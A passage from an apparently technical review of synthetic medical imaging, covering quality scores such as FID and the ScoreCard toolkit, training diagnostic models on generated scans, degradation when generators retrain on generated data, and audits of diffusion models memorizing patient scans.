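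Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, take a broader approach. They are scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but their ScoreCard toolkit is not an official FDA position. It organizes the evaluation of a synthetic data set around seven criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers | How the toolkit handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Similarity to the distribution of real data | Measured |
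| Coverage | Range and variety | Measured |
| Constraint | Agreement with anatomical and other rules | Measured |
| Completeness | Whether the necessary information is present | Measured |
| Consistency | Whether completeness holds across patient groups or over time | Measured |
| Comprehension | Clarity of the documentation | Judged qualitatively |
| Compliance | Regulations and institutional policies | Left to the data provider |

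The constraint criterion measures the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule, such as a limit on the shape of the skull. A distance between distributions can easily hide such errors. If 30 of 1,000 head CTs have an impossible skull, 20 have an implausible lesion, and 10 have both, then 40 images break a rule and the violation rate is 4%. The criterion identifies the faulty images and doesn't depend on a feature extractor having learned about skulls. It can't catch a lesion that looks plausible but is wrong for the patient's other anatomy unless someone has written a rule for that combination.

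Individual measurements can still be misleading. One of the toolkit's measures of coverage is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the feature values. With one feature, this is the range. If real values are spread from 0 to 10, a synthetic set with one image at 0, one at 10 and 998 at 5 has the same range but almost no variety. The toolkit also calculates variance and entropy, which would reveal the problem, and it keeps the results separate instead of averaging them.

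Kahaki and colleagues demonstrated the ScoreCard software on synthetic tissue slides, mammograms and head CTs, and report that it revealed biases and gaps in variety. For the slides, they compared 160 synthetic images with the 16 real ones whose cell outlines had guided the generator. Sixteen images are enough to show how the software works, but far too few to define the normal range of human tissue.

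### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers who damage scans choose the fault, its strength and usually how many images it affects. Seyfarth and colleagues, for instance, tested blur by blurring every scan in the set. A generator's own faults may be much rarer, such as a nodule invented in one scan out of 200, and a score that detects the planted fault could easily miss them. By the arithmetic of the tumour example, a fault coded as 0 (absent) or 1 (present) adds 1 to the FID if it affects every image, but only 0.005 if it affects one in 200.

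A damaged scan is real apart from the added fault, which makes the fault easier to detect. Generated images differ from real ones in many small ways. When Deo and colleagues moved from damaged scans to trained generators, nearly all the scores placed every generator far from real, and several reached their worst possible value. One more error, even a clinically important one, would barely change such a score. Combined faults could also partly cancel out, for example if one makes images too smooth and another adds noise, but the Seyfarth benchmark tested each fault separately.

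These experiments also can't estimate how often generators make a particular mistake, or whether it would mislead a doctor. They can only include mistakes that somebody has thought of. In the AAPM challenge, seven of the nine ranked entries produced ligaments that faded into the background. Five produced malformed versions of the jagged bursts of tissue found in one breast type, some of them rounded like splatter. The organisers found these faults by looking through the images, and only then identified a statistic that partly captured the malformed bursts.

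## Training diagnostic models on synthetic images

Researchers can also judge synthetic images by training a diagnostic model on them, testing it on scans from real patients, and comparing it with a model trained on real scans. This takes far longer than calculating an FID, but it measures diagnostic performance, which matters to hospitals. The result can still mislead, because a model's performance depends on much more than its training images.

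### The standard experiment

In *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images*, Akbar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) ran an unusually thorough test of training on synthetic images. They trained four GANs and a diffusion model on the BraTS dataset to generate brain MRI slices with matching tumour outlines. They then trained segmentation networks on real slices, synthetic slices or both, repeating each training run 10 times, and tested every network on real images from 56 patients. The table shows average Dice scores for a U-Net on two editions of BraTS. All these runs used ordinary augmentation, which adds simple variations of the training images, such as flipped copies.

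| Training images | 2020 edition (313 training patients) | 2021 edition (1,195 training patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.729 | 0.795 |
| Diffusion model only | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| StyleGAN 2 only | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| Real and diffusion model | 0.733 | 0.787 |
| Real and StyleGAN 2 | 0.737 | 0.728 |

In the smaller edition, many of the diffusion model's images closely resembled training images, so although they seemed as useful as real ones, the U-Net was partly learning from near-copies of real scans. In the larger edition, the same kind of model reached only 89% of the real-data score. Adding synthetic slices to real ones raised Dice by at most 0.008. With a Swin transformer, a newer type of network, adding them lowered Dice on the smaller edition from 0.743 to 0.709 or less.

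A baseline trained on augmented real images matters because flipping an image takes almost no computation. A researcher who compares real plus synthetic images with unaugmented real images may credit the generator with a gain that flipping would also have produced.

Models trained with and without synthetic images also need equal tuning for a fair comparison. In *Synthetic versus real*, Moreno-Tagle, Olveres and Escalante-Ramírez (2024) reported that their best classifier trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images was 87% accurate on outside data. A simpler network trained only on real images reached 93% because it benefited more from elaborate training methods. If they had tuned only the mixed-data model, they might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

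Test patients' scans must stay out of the generator's training set as well as the classifier's. Otherwise, the generator can produce near-copies of those scans, and a classifier trained on the copies can score well on the test by recognizing the same patients.

Finally, the test should include scans from other hospitals, particularly if researchers claim that synthetic images help under-represented groups there. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* describes a bone-scan study with four outside groups of patients. Its baseline model, trained on 181 real scans from one centre, had an AUC of 0.44 at that centre and between 0.49 and 0.63 elsewhere. The outside testing is a strength of the study, but the baseline was easy to improve on because its performance was close to guessing.

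### What 160 studies found

Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues reviewed 160 experiments of this general kind in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (October 2026). The review covers peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025 and excludes image-to-image models. GANs feature in 119 of the studies and diffusion models in only 28, so the results mostly describe older generators.

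For each comparison, the reviewers calculated the relative change in performance:

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score with synthetic images} - \text{score with real images}}{\text{score with real images}}$$

Training only on synthetic images lowered the Dice score by a median of 10.2%, for example from 0.80 to about 0.72. When synthetic images were added to real ones, the median change was an improvement on every measure in the table.

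| Measure | Median change when synthetic images join real ones |
|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged cases that are truly positive) | +7.8% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| AUC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

The 4.0% gain in AUC was relative to the original real data, and the reviewers recorded traditionally augmented data separately. Flips and rotations alone may therefore provide some of that gain. In Akbar's U-Net experiments, the best mixture improved Dice by only about 1% over an augmented baseline.

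A median over such different studies is more useful for summarizing the literature than for predicting what a hospital will gain. It combines X-rays, MRI and skin photographs, and gives each comparison equal weight whether it involved 50 patients or 50,000. A study that tested 10 networks could count 10 times. The importance of a given percentage gain also depends on the starting AUC. A 4% rise from 0.50 gives 0.52, which is still barely better than chance. A 4% rise from 0.95 gives 0.988, which cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 5% to 1.2%.

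Folguera-Profitós and colleagues couldn't weight the studies by their precision, because more than 80% lacked complete sample sizes and measures of variation. They rated only 60 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias, 67 as raising some concerns and 33 as raising high concern. These ratings are approximate, since the two assessors agreed only modestly before they discussed their differences (weighted κ = 0.32). A recurring concern was whether researchers had properly separated the data used to generate images from the data used for testing.

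Publication bias could account for much of the apparent benefit. A team whose synthetic images don't help may try another generator or never write a paper, and the review excluded preprints and conference abstracts, which might include some of the disappointing results. If synthetic images made no difference on average, results varied by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 6%, and only studies with a gain were published, the median published gain would be about 4%. Real publication is less selective, but a median gain of 4% is still weak evidence by itself. The loss from synthetic-only training is more convincing, because publication bias would tend to hide it.

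### Where a gain can come from

A generator trained on scans from 500 patients can produce 50,000 images, but those images contain information from only those 500 patients. The data-processing inequality implies that a perfect training method that already used the real scans could gain nothing from images generated from them alone. Any gain has to come from using the same scans better or from information outside them.

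Regularization can make better use of scans by discouraging a network from learning accidental details of a small training set. In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net to outline fluid in retinal scans of people with diabetes. They started with up to 650 real scans, then added mirrored copies, then images from a GAN. Each addition improved the Dice score, with diminishing returns. The GAN images therefore provided a benefit beyond mirroring, although mirroring is only one of many ordinary augmentations.

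Synthetic images can also balance the classes. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 78,537 training photographs of eyes without referable glaucoma (glaucoma that warrants a specialist's attention) and only 2,616 of eyes with it, so they generated 75,921 glaucoma images to make the classes equal. Showing the classifier each real glaucoma photograph 30 times, or penalizing mistakes on those photographs 30 times as heavily, would serve the same purpose with much less computation. Synthetic images should be credited with more than balancing the classes only if they outperform these methods.

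Pretraining on outside data can give a model information that the local scans don't contain. In Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, a diffusion model pretrained on everyday photographs reached an FID of 42.5 (lower is better) with a quarter of the medical data, compared with 55.5 for a model trained on all the medical data without pretraining. A model can learn from photographs about edges and how neighbouring parts of an image fit together, but not what a tumour looks like.

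In *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026), Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues trained diffusion models on public CT scans of kidney tumours from other patients, then used the models to add one tumour to each of 160 healthy scans from a hospital in Tartu, Estonia. Because the software set each tumour's position and shape, it also supplied the outline used as a label, so no expert had to draw one. The researchers wrote rules that kept tumours attached to the kidney and out of the bones.

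The team trained segmentation models on these scans plus 4, 8 or 16 real tumour scans, then tested the models on 78 other patients from the hospital. They compared three ways of drawing a tumour: slice by slice (2D), slice by slice with the two preceding slices as context (2.5D), and as a whole volume (3D). The FID column shows how much the generated tumours differ from real ones from the hospital.

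| Training data | Dice, 4 real scans | False-positive rate, 4 real scans | Dice, 16 real scans | False-positive rate, 16 real scans | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.844 | 16.4% | 0.904 | 18.6% | – |
| Real and 2D | 0.774 | 17.3% | 0.901 | 15.9% | 66.7 |
| Real and 2.5D | 0.855 | 3.0% | 0.939 | 6.4% | 66.0 |
| Real and 3D | 0.819 | 2.2% | 0.939 | 6.5% | 80.8 |

The main benefit was fewer false alarms. It isn't clear whether the models trained only on real images also trained on the 160 healthy scans. If they didn't, some of the benefit could come from seeing more healthy anatomy. But the 2D method used the same scans and barely reduced false alarms, so the extra anatomy alone is unlikely to explain the benefit.

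A more important missing comparison is with a model trained directly on the public tumour scans, which already had outlines. Without it, readers can't tell whether the generator made better use of those scans than adding them to the training set would have. The results also depended heavily on which real scans the team picked. With only four, Dice under the 2.5D method ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

Labels generated along with synthetic images are useful only if they are correct. Wu and colleagues also generated optical coherence tomography scans from sketches of the retina's layers, which supplied the outlines for each scan. They then tested these scans with a segmentation model trained on real ones, and its outlines matched the supplied outlines with a Dice score of only 0.78. Some of the mismatch may come from the segmentation model's errors, but where the supplied outlines are wrong, a network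 trained on them will learn to reproduce the mistakes.

### Whether FID predicts usefulness

Training a diagnostic model for every candidate generator takes a lot of computation, so researchers would like to use FID to choose the most useful generator. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

| Study | Generators or versions compared | Training images for the diagnostic model | Did a lower FID go with better results? |
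|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, glaucoma, GAN | 10 | Real and synthetic | No, with worse results |
| Wu and colleagues, glaucoma, diffusion | 7 | Real and synthetic | No significant link |
| Sedykh and colleagues, kidney tumours | 3 | Real and synthetic | No |
| Akbar and colleagues, brain tumours | 5 | Synthetic only | Not consistently |
| Wallace and colleagues, retinal fluid | Several | Real and synthetic | Yes, up to a point |
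| Georgiou and colleagues, 19 conditions | 2 | Synthetic only | Yes |

Wu's team saved a GAN at 10 points during its training, as its FID fell from 176 to 17, and compared classifiers trained on each version's images. In about 38 of the 45 possible pairs of versions, the one with the lower FID gave the worse classifier. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of +0.69, on a scale from −1 (the lower FID always gives the better classifier) to +1 (it always gives the worse one). Six other scores, including one based on a network trained on retinal images, did no better.

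The cause is uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later images may have been less varied, lacked difficult cases or matched their labels poorly. The design allows another explanation, which the experiment didn't test. About 97% of the glaucoma images in the balanced training set were synthetic, while all the images without glaucoma were real, so a classifier could do well in training by detecting traces of the generator. If the synthetic images were crude, the classifier might treat them as a distinct group and learn the real glaucoma cases separately. More realistic images might distort what it learned about the disease.

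For diffusion models, the same team found no significant link on either type of retinal image. This is limited evidence against FID, because each test compared only seven settings and could easily have missed a moderate relationship. At least 18 of the 21 pairs of settings would have had to agree for a result to reach the usual threshold for significance.

In the kidney study, the researchers calculated FID on single slices, so it couldn't measure consistency between slices, which seems to have mattered most. Tumours drawn one slice at a time looked realistic in each slice, but their brightness changed 3.7 times as much between neighbouring slices as it did with the 2.5D method. Akbar's team calculated FID on one type of MRI image and left out the tumour outlines. On the smaller edition of BraTS, StyleGAN 2 had the worst FID of the five generators (85) but the second-best Dice. StyleGAN 1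 had a much better FID (45), but a U-Net trained only on its images had a Dice of just 0.09.

Georgiou and colleagues found a more encouraging result. They generated 100,000 CT and MRI slices with each of two diffusion models, one of which had pretrained on photographs. Both sets contained the same mix of 19 conditions. They then trained a classifier on each set and measured its macro-F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

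$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over all the conditions, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Training on images from the pretrained model, which had an FID of 40.8, gave a macro-F1 of 0.47. The other model had an FID of 72.7 and gave 0.43, while training on real images gave 0.72. The generator with the lower FID also gave the higher macro-F1, but a 44% reduction in FID closed only about a seventh of the macro-F1 gap to real images.

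Wallace's results connect the two sides of the dispute. Images with a very high FID hardly improved the segmentation of retinal fluid, and images with a lower FID helped more. But the curve that usually fitted best rises and then falls:

$$\text{Dice} = \text{Dice}_0 + A \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln(\text{FID}) - m}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\text{Dice}_0$ is the score without extra images, $A$ is the greatest gain, and $m$ and $s$ set the position and width of the peak. For the GAN images, the fitted peaks lie at FIDs between about 93 and 109, with gains of 0.04 to 0.06. Wallace and colleagues suspect that images with lower FIDs were too similar to the training scans to add much. They had few data sets in that range, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

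These findings can all be true because resemblance to real scans matters more in some experiments than in others. A generator that only copied its training set would have an almost perfect FID, and a classifier trained on the copies alone would do as well as one trained on the real scans. Adding the copies to the real scans, however, would give the classifier no new information. A lower FID is therefore more likely to help when synthetic images replace real ones, as in Georgiou's experiment, than when they supplement them, as in Wu's.

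Replacing unrecognizable synthetic images with plausible ones will usually improve a diagnostic model, but once the images are plausible, correct outlines or consistent slices may matter more than further gains in image quality. A developer can reasonably use FID to discard generators that obviously fail, then compare the rest by training diagnostic models on their images.

### Repeated training on generated data

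Synthetic images can cause a different problem if they enter medical archives without a label, because future generators may train on them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a diffusion model on 5,534 real chest X-rays, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and generated the same number of synthetic ones. They then trained a second model only on the synthetic images, a third only on the second model's images, and so on until they had five models.

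FID rose from 22.9 to 115.9 over the four rounds of retraining. Enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lungs were all common in the real X-rays and remained fairly common. Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much less common. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and the range of ages narrowed towards 60. These figures come from software, not radiologists, so some findings may seem rarer because the classifier couldn't recognize them in poor images. The paper's abstract lists fluid around the lungs among the findings that vanish, which doesn't match its results for images.

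Small losses accumulate because each generator learns from the previous generator's images. Suppose 10% of real X-rays show a finding, and every generator produces it 20% less often than it appears in the training data. The first generator shows it in 8% of images, the second in 6.4% and the fifth in 3.3%. Making five times as many images doesn't help, because the percentage stays the same. If half of each new training set is real X-rays, the decline stops at about 6.7%.

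Among the remedies that He and colleagues tested, increasing the number of synthetic images fivefold improved the final FID by only about 10% and didn't correct the excess of men. Mixing in real X-rays worked better, though not consistently. The team measured the distortion in age as the average number of years the ages would have to shift to match the real distribution. That figure was 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 when 25% were real, 8.6 at 50% and 7.6 at 75%. The balance between men and women was closest to the original at 50%.

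Filtering out poor synthetic images also helped. With 25% real data, it improved the final FID by 40%, to nearly the level of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data. A filter that keeps only typical images could worsen the loss of rare diseases. In a parallel experiment on written reports, the team tried to prevent this by keeping the synthetic reports closest to real ones while favouring the most unusual real reports. The final model still used only 93 different words, compared with 43 without the filter and several thousand at the start.

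Contamination through reports may be the more immediate risk, since researchers often extract labels for training images from reports. He et al. trained a model to write reports on real chest X-rays, then trained each successor on the same X-rays paired with the previous model's reports. The share of reports that read "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%. The results for individual diseases are less reliable. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%, while in another the final model reported it in 95% of X-rays.

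The simulation was much harsher than anything likely in a hospital, where real scans would keep arriving and contamination would build up slowly. The team also tested a single round of training on synthetic data. A classifier trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays had lower AUCs for most conditions than one trained on 5,000 real X-rays, with the largest gap, 0.13, for lung lesions. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. He and colleagues want hospitals to label AI-generated content permanently and require a minimum share of real data whenever they retrain a model. Hospitals would need the labels to enforce that minimum, because otherwise they couldn't tell which data is real.

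## Audits of how much patient data a model reproduces

A hospital that shared near-copies like those from Akbar's diffusion model would be releasing some of its patients' scans. Researchers measure how often models copy their training scans by generating images and counting the copies.

### How an audit works

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because a copy that the model has flipped or rotated by a few degrees differs from the original almost everywhere. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, instead compared embeddings, short lists of numbers that a separate network computes from each image. Their audit has five steps:

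1. Train the generator, then produce as many images as the training set contains.
2. Train the embedding network to give a scan and its flipped, rotated or re-contrasted versions similar embeddings, and to give different scans dissimilar ones.
3. For each training image, find the most similar image from patients outside the training set, using the correlation between embeddings. Set the copy threshold at the 95th percentile of these correlations.
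4. For each training image, find the most similar generated image. If the correlation exceeds the threshold, the training image counts as memorized.
5. Count the generated images that exceed the threshold for at least one training image. These are the copies.

Because two people's anatomy can look alike, step 3 counts a generated image as suspicious only if it is closer to a training scan than another patient's scan would normally be.

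The number of training images a model memorizes can differ greatly from the number of copies it generates. Suppose a model trained on 100 scans generates 100 images, 60 of which are copies of only 30 different scans. The model has then memorized 30% of its training data, which indicates how many patients it exposes, and 60% of its output consists of copies, which a hospital would have to remove from the synthetic data set.

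### Copying in four kinds of scan

Dar and colleagues audited seven latent diffusion models built with two widely used software packages, MedDiff and MONAI. To check the copy detector, one person took random samples of 100 training images and labelled whether the generated image nearest to each was a copy. The last two columns show how often the detector agreed with these labels.

| Training images | Model | Training images memorized | Outputs that were copies | Detector's sensitivity | Detector's specificity |
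|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 coronary artery CTs | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| 242 coronary artery CTs | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 94.7% |
| 904 knee MRIs | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 904 knee MRIs | MONAI | 48.3% | 87.4% | 100% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% | – | – |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% | 80.6% | 94.3% |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% | 83.3% | 94.2% |

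On average, the models memorized 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of their outputs were copies. These averages give each model equal weight, so the 242 coronary CTs count twice and the 10,000 X-rays once. These are also percentages of images, and the X-rays came from 2,587 patients, so the share of patients with at least one copied X-ray could be well above the 32.6% of X-rays that were copied.

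The detector's missed copies and false positives partly cancel out. If the model had copied 34.6% of the X-rays, the detector would have found 83.3% of those and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest, for a total of 28.8% + 3.8% = 32.6%, which matches the reported figure.

The threshold also guarantees some false alarms. Because 5% of training images have a match above it among unseen patients' images, a generator that never copied would still appear to memorize about 5% of its training images if it produced as many images as there were unseen ones. Dar and colleagues measured false alarms by running the detector on scans that the generator had not trained on. It flagged 2.2% of the brain MRIs and 5.9% of the X-rays as memorized, far below the figures for the training data.

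The audit didn't include this check for the coronary CTs or knee MRIs. False alarms are probably more common there because the models generated about four times as many images as there were unseen scans, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match by chance. If 5% of training images have a chance match in one batch of unseen images, up to $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, could have one in four batches. That is less than half of what the audit found, but it makes the knee and coronary figures less precise than they look.

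Two experts graded a sample of the detected copies from the MONAI models. Of 25 coronary CTs, one expert judged 16 to be exact copies apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other judged 22 to be. The X-rays were looser copies. Of 50 X-rays, one expert judged 6 to be exact copies and the other judged 13 to be, and each rejected 6 as not copies. Most of the others lacked small vessels or foreign objects that appeared in the original.

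Dar and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that latent diffusion models memorize more than other generators. A transformer trained on the codes of an autoencoder memorized 49.6% of the coronary CTs, 58.3% of the knee MRIs and 40.2% of the brain MRIs, more than either diffusion model in each case. GANs memorized much less, but their 3D scans were too unrealistic for a useful comparison. The X-ray GAN is a fairer comparison, because radiologists rated its images nearly as highly as the diffusion model's. The detector flagged only 4.5% of the GAN's X-rays as copies, which is below the detector's false-alarm rate of 7.9% for X-rays.

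### What makes a model copy more

The team then changed one aspect of the MONAI models at a time. The table shows the share of training images memorized. The augmentation used random flips and slight rotations.

| Version | Coronary CT | Knee MRI | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.5% | 48.3% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| Smaller network | 37.2% | 21.9% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| Larger network | 35.1% | 45.8% | 27.2% | 30.9% |
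| Standard with augmentation | 36.0% | 27.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

A smaller network and augmentation each reduced X-ray memorization to about the false-alarm rate. Neither reduced it much for the coronary CTs, probably because even the smaller network had enough capacity to store 242 of them. Augmentation also led the brain model to generate unrealistic scans and caused some X-rays to lose wires or have a blurred "L", the marker for the patient's left side.

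When each X-ray appeared equally often in training regardless of the size of the training set, the share memorized fell from 54.7% with 5,000 X-rays to 17.7% with 20,000, but the number memorized rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Some of the rise may be due to the larger batches of generated images. When the team instead fixed the total number of training steps, so that each of the 20,000 X-rays appeared less often, the model memorized only 5.7% of them. This fits Bonnaire's finding that copying begins after a certain number of steps per image.

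Longer training increased memorization on all four data sets. The X-ray model's FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, but the standard model was trained for 200,000, so much of the extra training increased memorization without improving FID.

The result also depends on how many images the auditors generate. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images from the brain model, they found that 20.8%, 31.5% and 49.7% of training scans were memorized, while about 49% of the generated images were copies each time. Additional false alarms account for only a few percentage points of the increase in memorized scans. A hospital that releases 500 images therefore exposes fewer patients than one that releases the model, because anyone with the model can keep generating images.

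An audit that finds no copies of a patient's images doesn't prove that the model can't produce one. If 30,000 generated images include no copies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million generated images would include about 100 copies.

### Rare patients are copied or forgotten

Averages also hide which patients a model copies. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted rare marks in training images and looked for them in the output. Some marks were plain grey circles, and others were realistic, such as part of a medical device blended into a chest X-ray. They used one classifier to detect the mark and another to identify the patient whose image had carried it.

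Ideally, a model would learn the mark as a feature any patient might have and include it in images of new patients. If it reproduces the mark together with the original patient, it violates that patient's privacy. If it never generates the mark, it has lost a rare feature of the data, which Dombrowski and Kainz treat as a failure of fairness.

In one experiment, researchers marked a single chest X-ray, trained models on sets of 875 to 28,007 X-rays, and generated 30,000 images with each model. The "expected" column shows how many copies of the marked X-ray there would be if a model reproduced every training image equally often.

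| Training X-rays | Expected copies | Copies found | FID on unseen images | t′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 | 29.3 | 0.86 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 | 32.0 | 0.67 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 | 38.4 | 0.72 |
| 14,003 | 2.1 | 0 | 41.4 | 0.66 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 | 39.4 | 0.60 |

With 875 X-rays, the model copied the marked patient more often than expected. As the training set grew, it stopped reproducing the patient. The evidence for this change is strongest in the middle rows. With 28,007 X-rays, a model that reproduced every patient equally often would still produce no copies of the marked patient about a third of the time ($e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$), so the absence of copies there is weak evidence. The two smallest training sets also gave the lowest FIDs, so choosing a model by FID would again favour copying.

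The last column, t′, measures a risk that counting generated copies can miss. The researchers add noise to the marked image, let the model remove it, and check whether the result shows the same patient. A high t′ means that the model can recover the patient's image even from a very noisy version. At 7,001 X-rays, t′ was almost as high as at 875, although none of the generated images showed the patient. The model could apparently still reproduce the image, even if ordinary sampling rarely produced it.

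Dombrowski and Kainz next tested models that take an input, such as a line from a radiology report. They measured how surprising each input is by its information content, $I(c) = -\log_2 p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the input's share of the training data. The rarest diagnosis appeared in 114 of 38,493 training X-rays, which gives 8.4 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the most common one, which appeared in about 13,300.

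The researchers added each mark to 1, 5, 10 or 20 training images with either very unusual or very common inputs. The table shows how many generated images contained the mark, with the number that reproduced the whole training image in brackets.

| Input | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Report text, unusual | 0 | 55 (47) | 111 (108) | 195 (180) |
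| Report text, common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image features, unusual | 0 | 23 (23) | 34 (33) | 57 (57) |
| Image features, common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 (15) |
| Diagnosis, rarest | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) | 38 (22) |
| Diagnosis, most common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| Lung outline, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unusual report text could lead the model to reproduce particular scans, including a mark on them. The mark disappeared with common text, even though one standard phrase accompanied 50 training images, 20 of which carried the mark. The test of lung outlines was weak evidence that they are safe, despite the results in the table, because the model often failed to generate a usable image from an unusual outline, and the outlines didn't include the marks.

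The paper concludes that models don't reproduce truly unique marks, with or without an input. Its second experiment supports this, but in the first, a model reproduced a mark 47 times even though it appeared in only one of 875 X-rays. A safer reading is that a model is more likely to omit a unique patient's data than copy it when the data set is large, but that there is a real risk of copying when the data set is small.

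These results show that protecting privacy can conflict with representing rare patients fairly. Of the 195 images that the text model generated with the most frequent mark, 180 were copies. If a hospital filtered out every copy, only 15 marked images would remain when there should be 200. If the mark were a rare disease, it would appear in the shared data at less than a tenth of its true rate, and a classifier trained on the data might miss it.

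*Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that its model's synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than its synthetic healthy anatomy did. The paper suggests that tumours are easier to memorize because each has a more distinctive shape and position.

### Do the detectors catch the copies?

Later tests cast doubt on the kind of detector that Dar and colleagues used. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a brain MRI generator to memorize images by repeating them up to 15 times and giving each one a unique prompt. Three observers then labelled 8,780 pairs of real and generated slices as unrelated, near-duplicates or exact duplicates. When the team retrained Dar's detector on this data, it found only 1.8% of the exact duplicates.

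The threshold explained only some of the missed duplicates. Even with a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, Dar's method found 23% of exact duplicates, compared with 94% for the team's own detector, DeepSSIM++. Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* that their version of Dar's method caught 11.2% of duplicates in an earlier test on chest X-rays.

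These results are hard to reconcile with the sensitivities of 80% to 100% that Dar's team reported. The two groups used different images and definitions, and each chose the conditions for testing its own detector. If Dar's detector missed as many copies in the original audit as in the later tests, true memorization would be higher than reported. At the least, a detector that works on one data set needs a fresh check on labelled pairs before it is used on another.

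DeepSSIM++ learns to predict the SSIM that two images would have if they were aligned, so it tolerates the shifts and rotations that make ordinary SSIM unreliable. On slices that had been flipped, rotated or re-contrasted, it averaged an F1 of 0.81 over the three categories, while SSIM fell to 0.30. It also compared about 200 million pairs in 5 seconds, whereas SSIM took 90 minutes on a graphics processor. At its normal thresholds, however, DeepSSIM++ correctly labelled only 58% of the exact duplicates among the altered slices. It probably labelled many of the others as near-duplicates, which a human reviewer could still catch.

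Two audits of the same model could report very different rates of memorization, depending on how strictly they define a duplicate. The original DeepSSIM had a precision of 89% for duplicates in the 2025 test on aligned brain scans, but only 33% in 2026, after the team had revised the labels and required every anatomical structure to match.

A generator can also expose a patient by producing a new image of recognizably the same person, even if it doesn't copy a particular scan. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) tested for both copied images and new images of the same person, using chest X-rays, chest CTs, skin photographs and celebrity faces. The table shows the share of cases each detector found at a threshold that rejects 5% of images of new people. "Degraded" means the researchers blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged the image.

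| Detector | Degraded copy | Another image of the same person | Degraded image of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, an image fingerprint | 56.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SSCD, a general copy detector | 48.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Contrastive network like Dar's | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ArcFace, a face-recognition method | 43.0% | 44.4% | 6.3% |
| LCMem | 69.6% | 43.3% | 20.6% |

LCMem was the best overall detector in this comparison, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the degraded images of known people. The damage was severe, so ordinary generated images may be easier to match. LCMem works directly on the compressed codes of latent diffusion models and takes 1.3 milliseconds to compare an image with 122,825 training images. In a test on faces, it could recognize the person after 20 of the 32 denoising steps, so a program could stop generating a copy partway through.

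### When a copy identifies someone

A copied chest X-ray has no name on it, so most people who saw it wouldn't know whose it was. Identifying the patient requires other information, such as writing left on the image, demographic details or an earlier scan of the same person, which Dar and colleagues mention. They cite Packhäuser and colleagues, who matched X-rays of the same patient taken at different times, even when the patient's condition had changed. An insurer with an old X-ray could in principle match it to a supposedly synthetic one and learn about a newer disease.

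Some images identify people much more readily than others. Scardace and colleagues cite a study that matched brain MRIs to individuals with 100% accuracy. But no detector in the LCMem study did much better than guessing on skin photographs of people outside its training data, because a close-up of one lesion reveals little about whose skin it is. An unusual object in an image can also identify someone. Dombrowski and Kainz give the example of an attacker who knows that someone swallowed a ring, searches the synthetic images for a ring and finds that person's X-ray.

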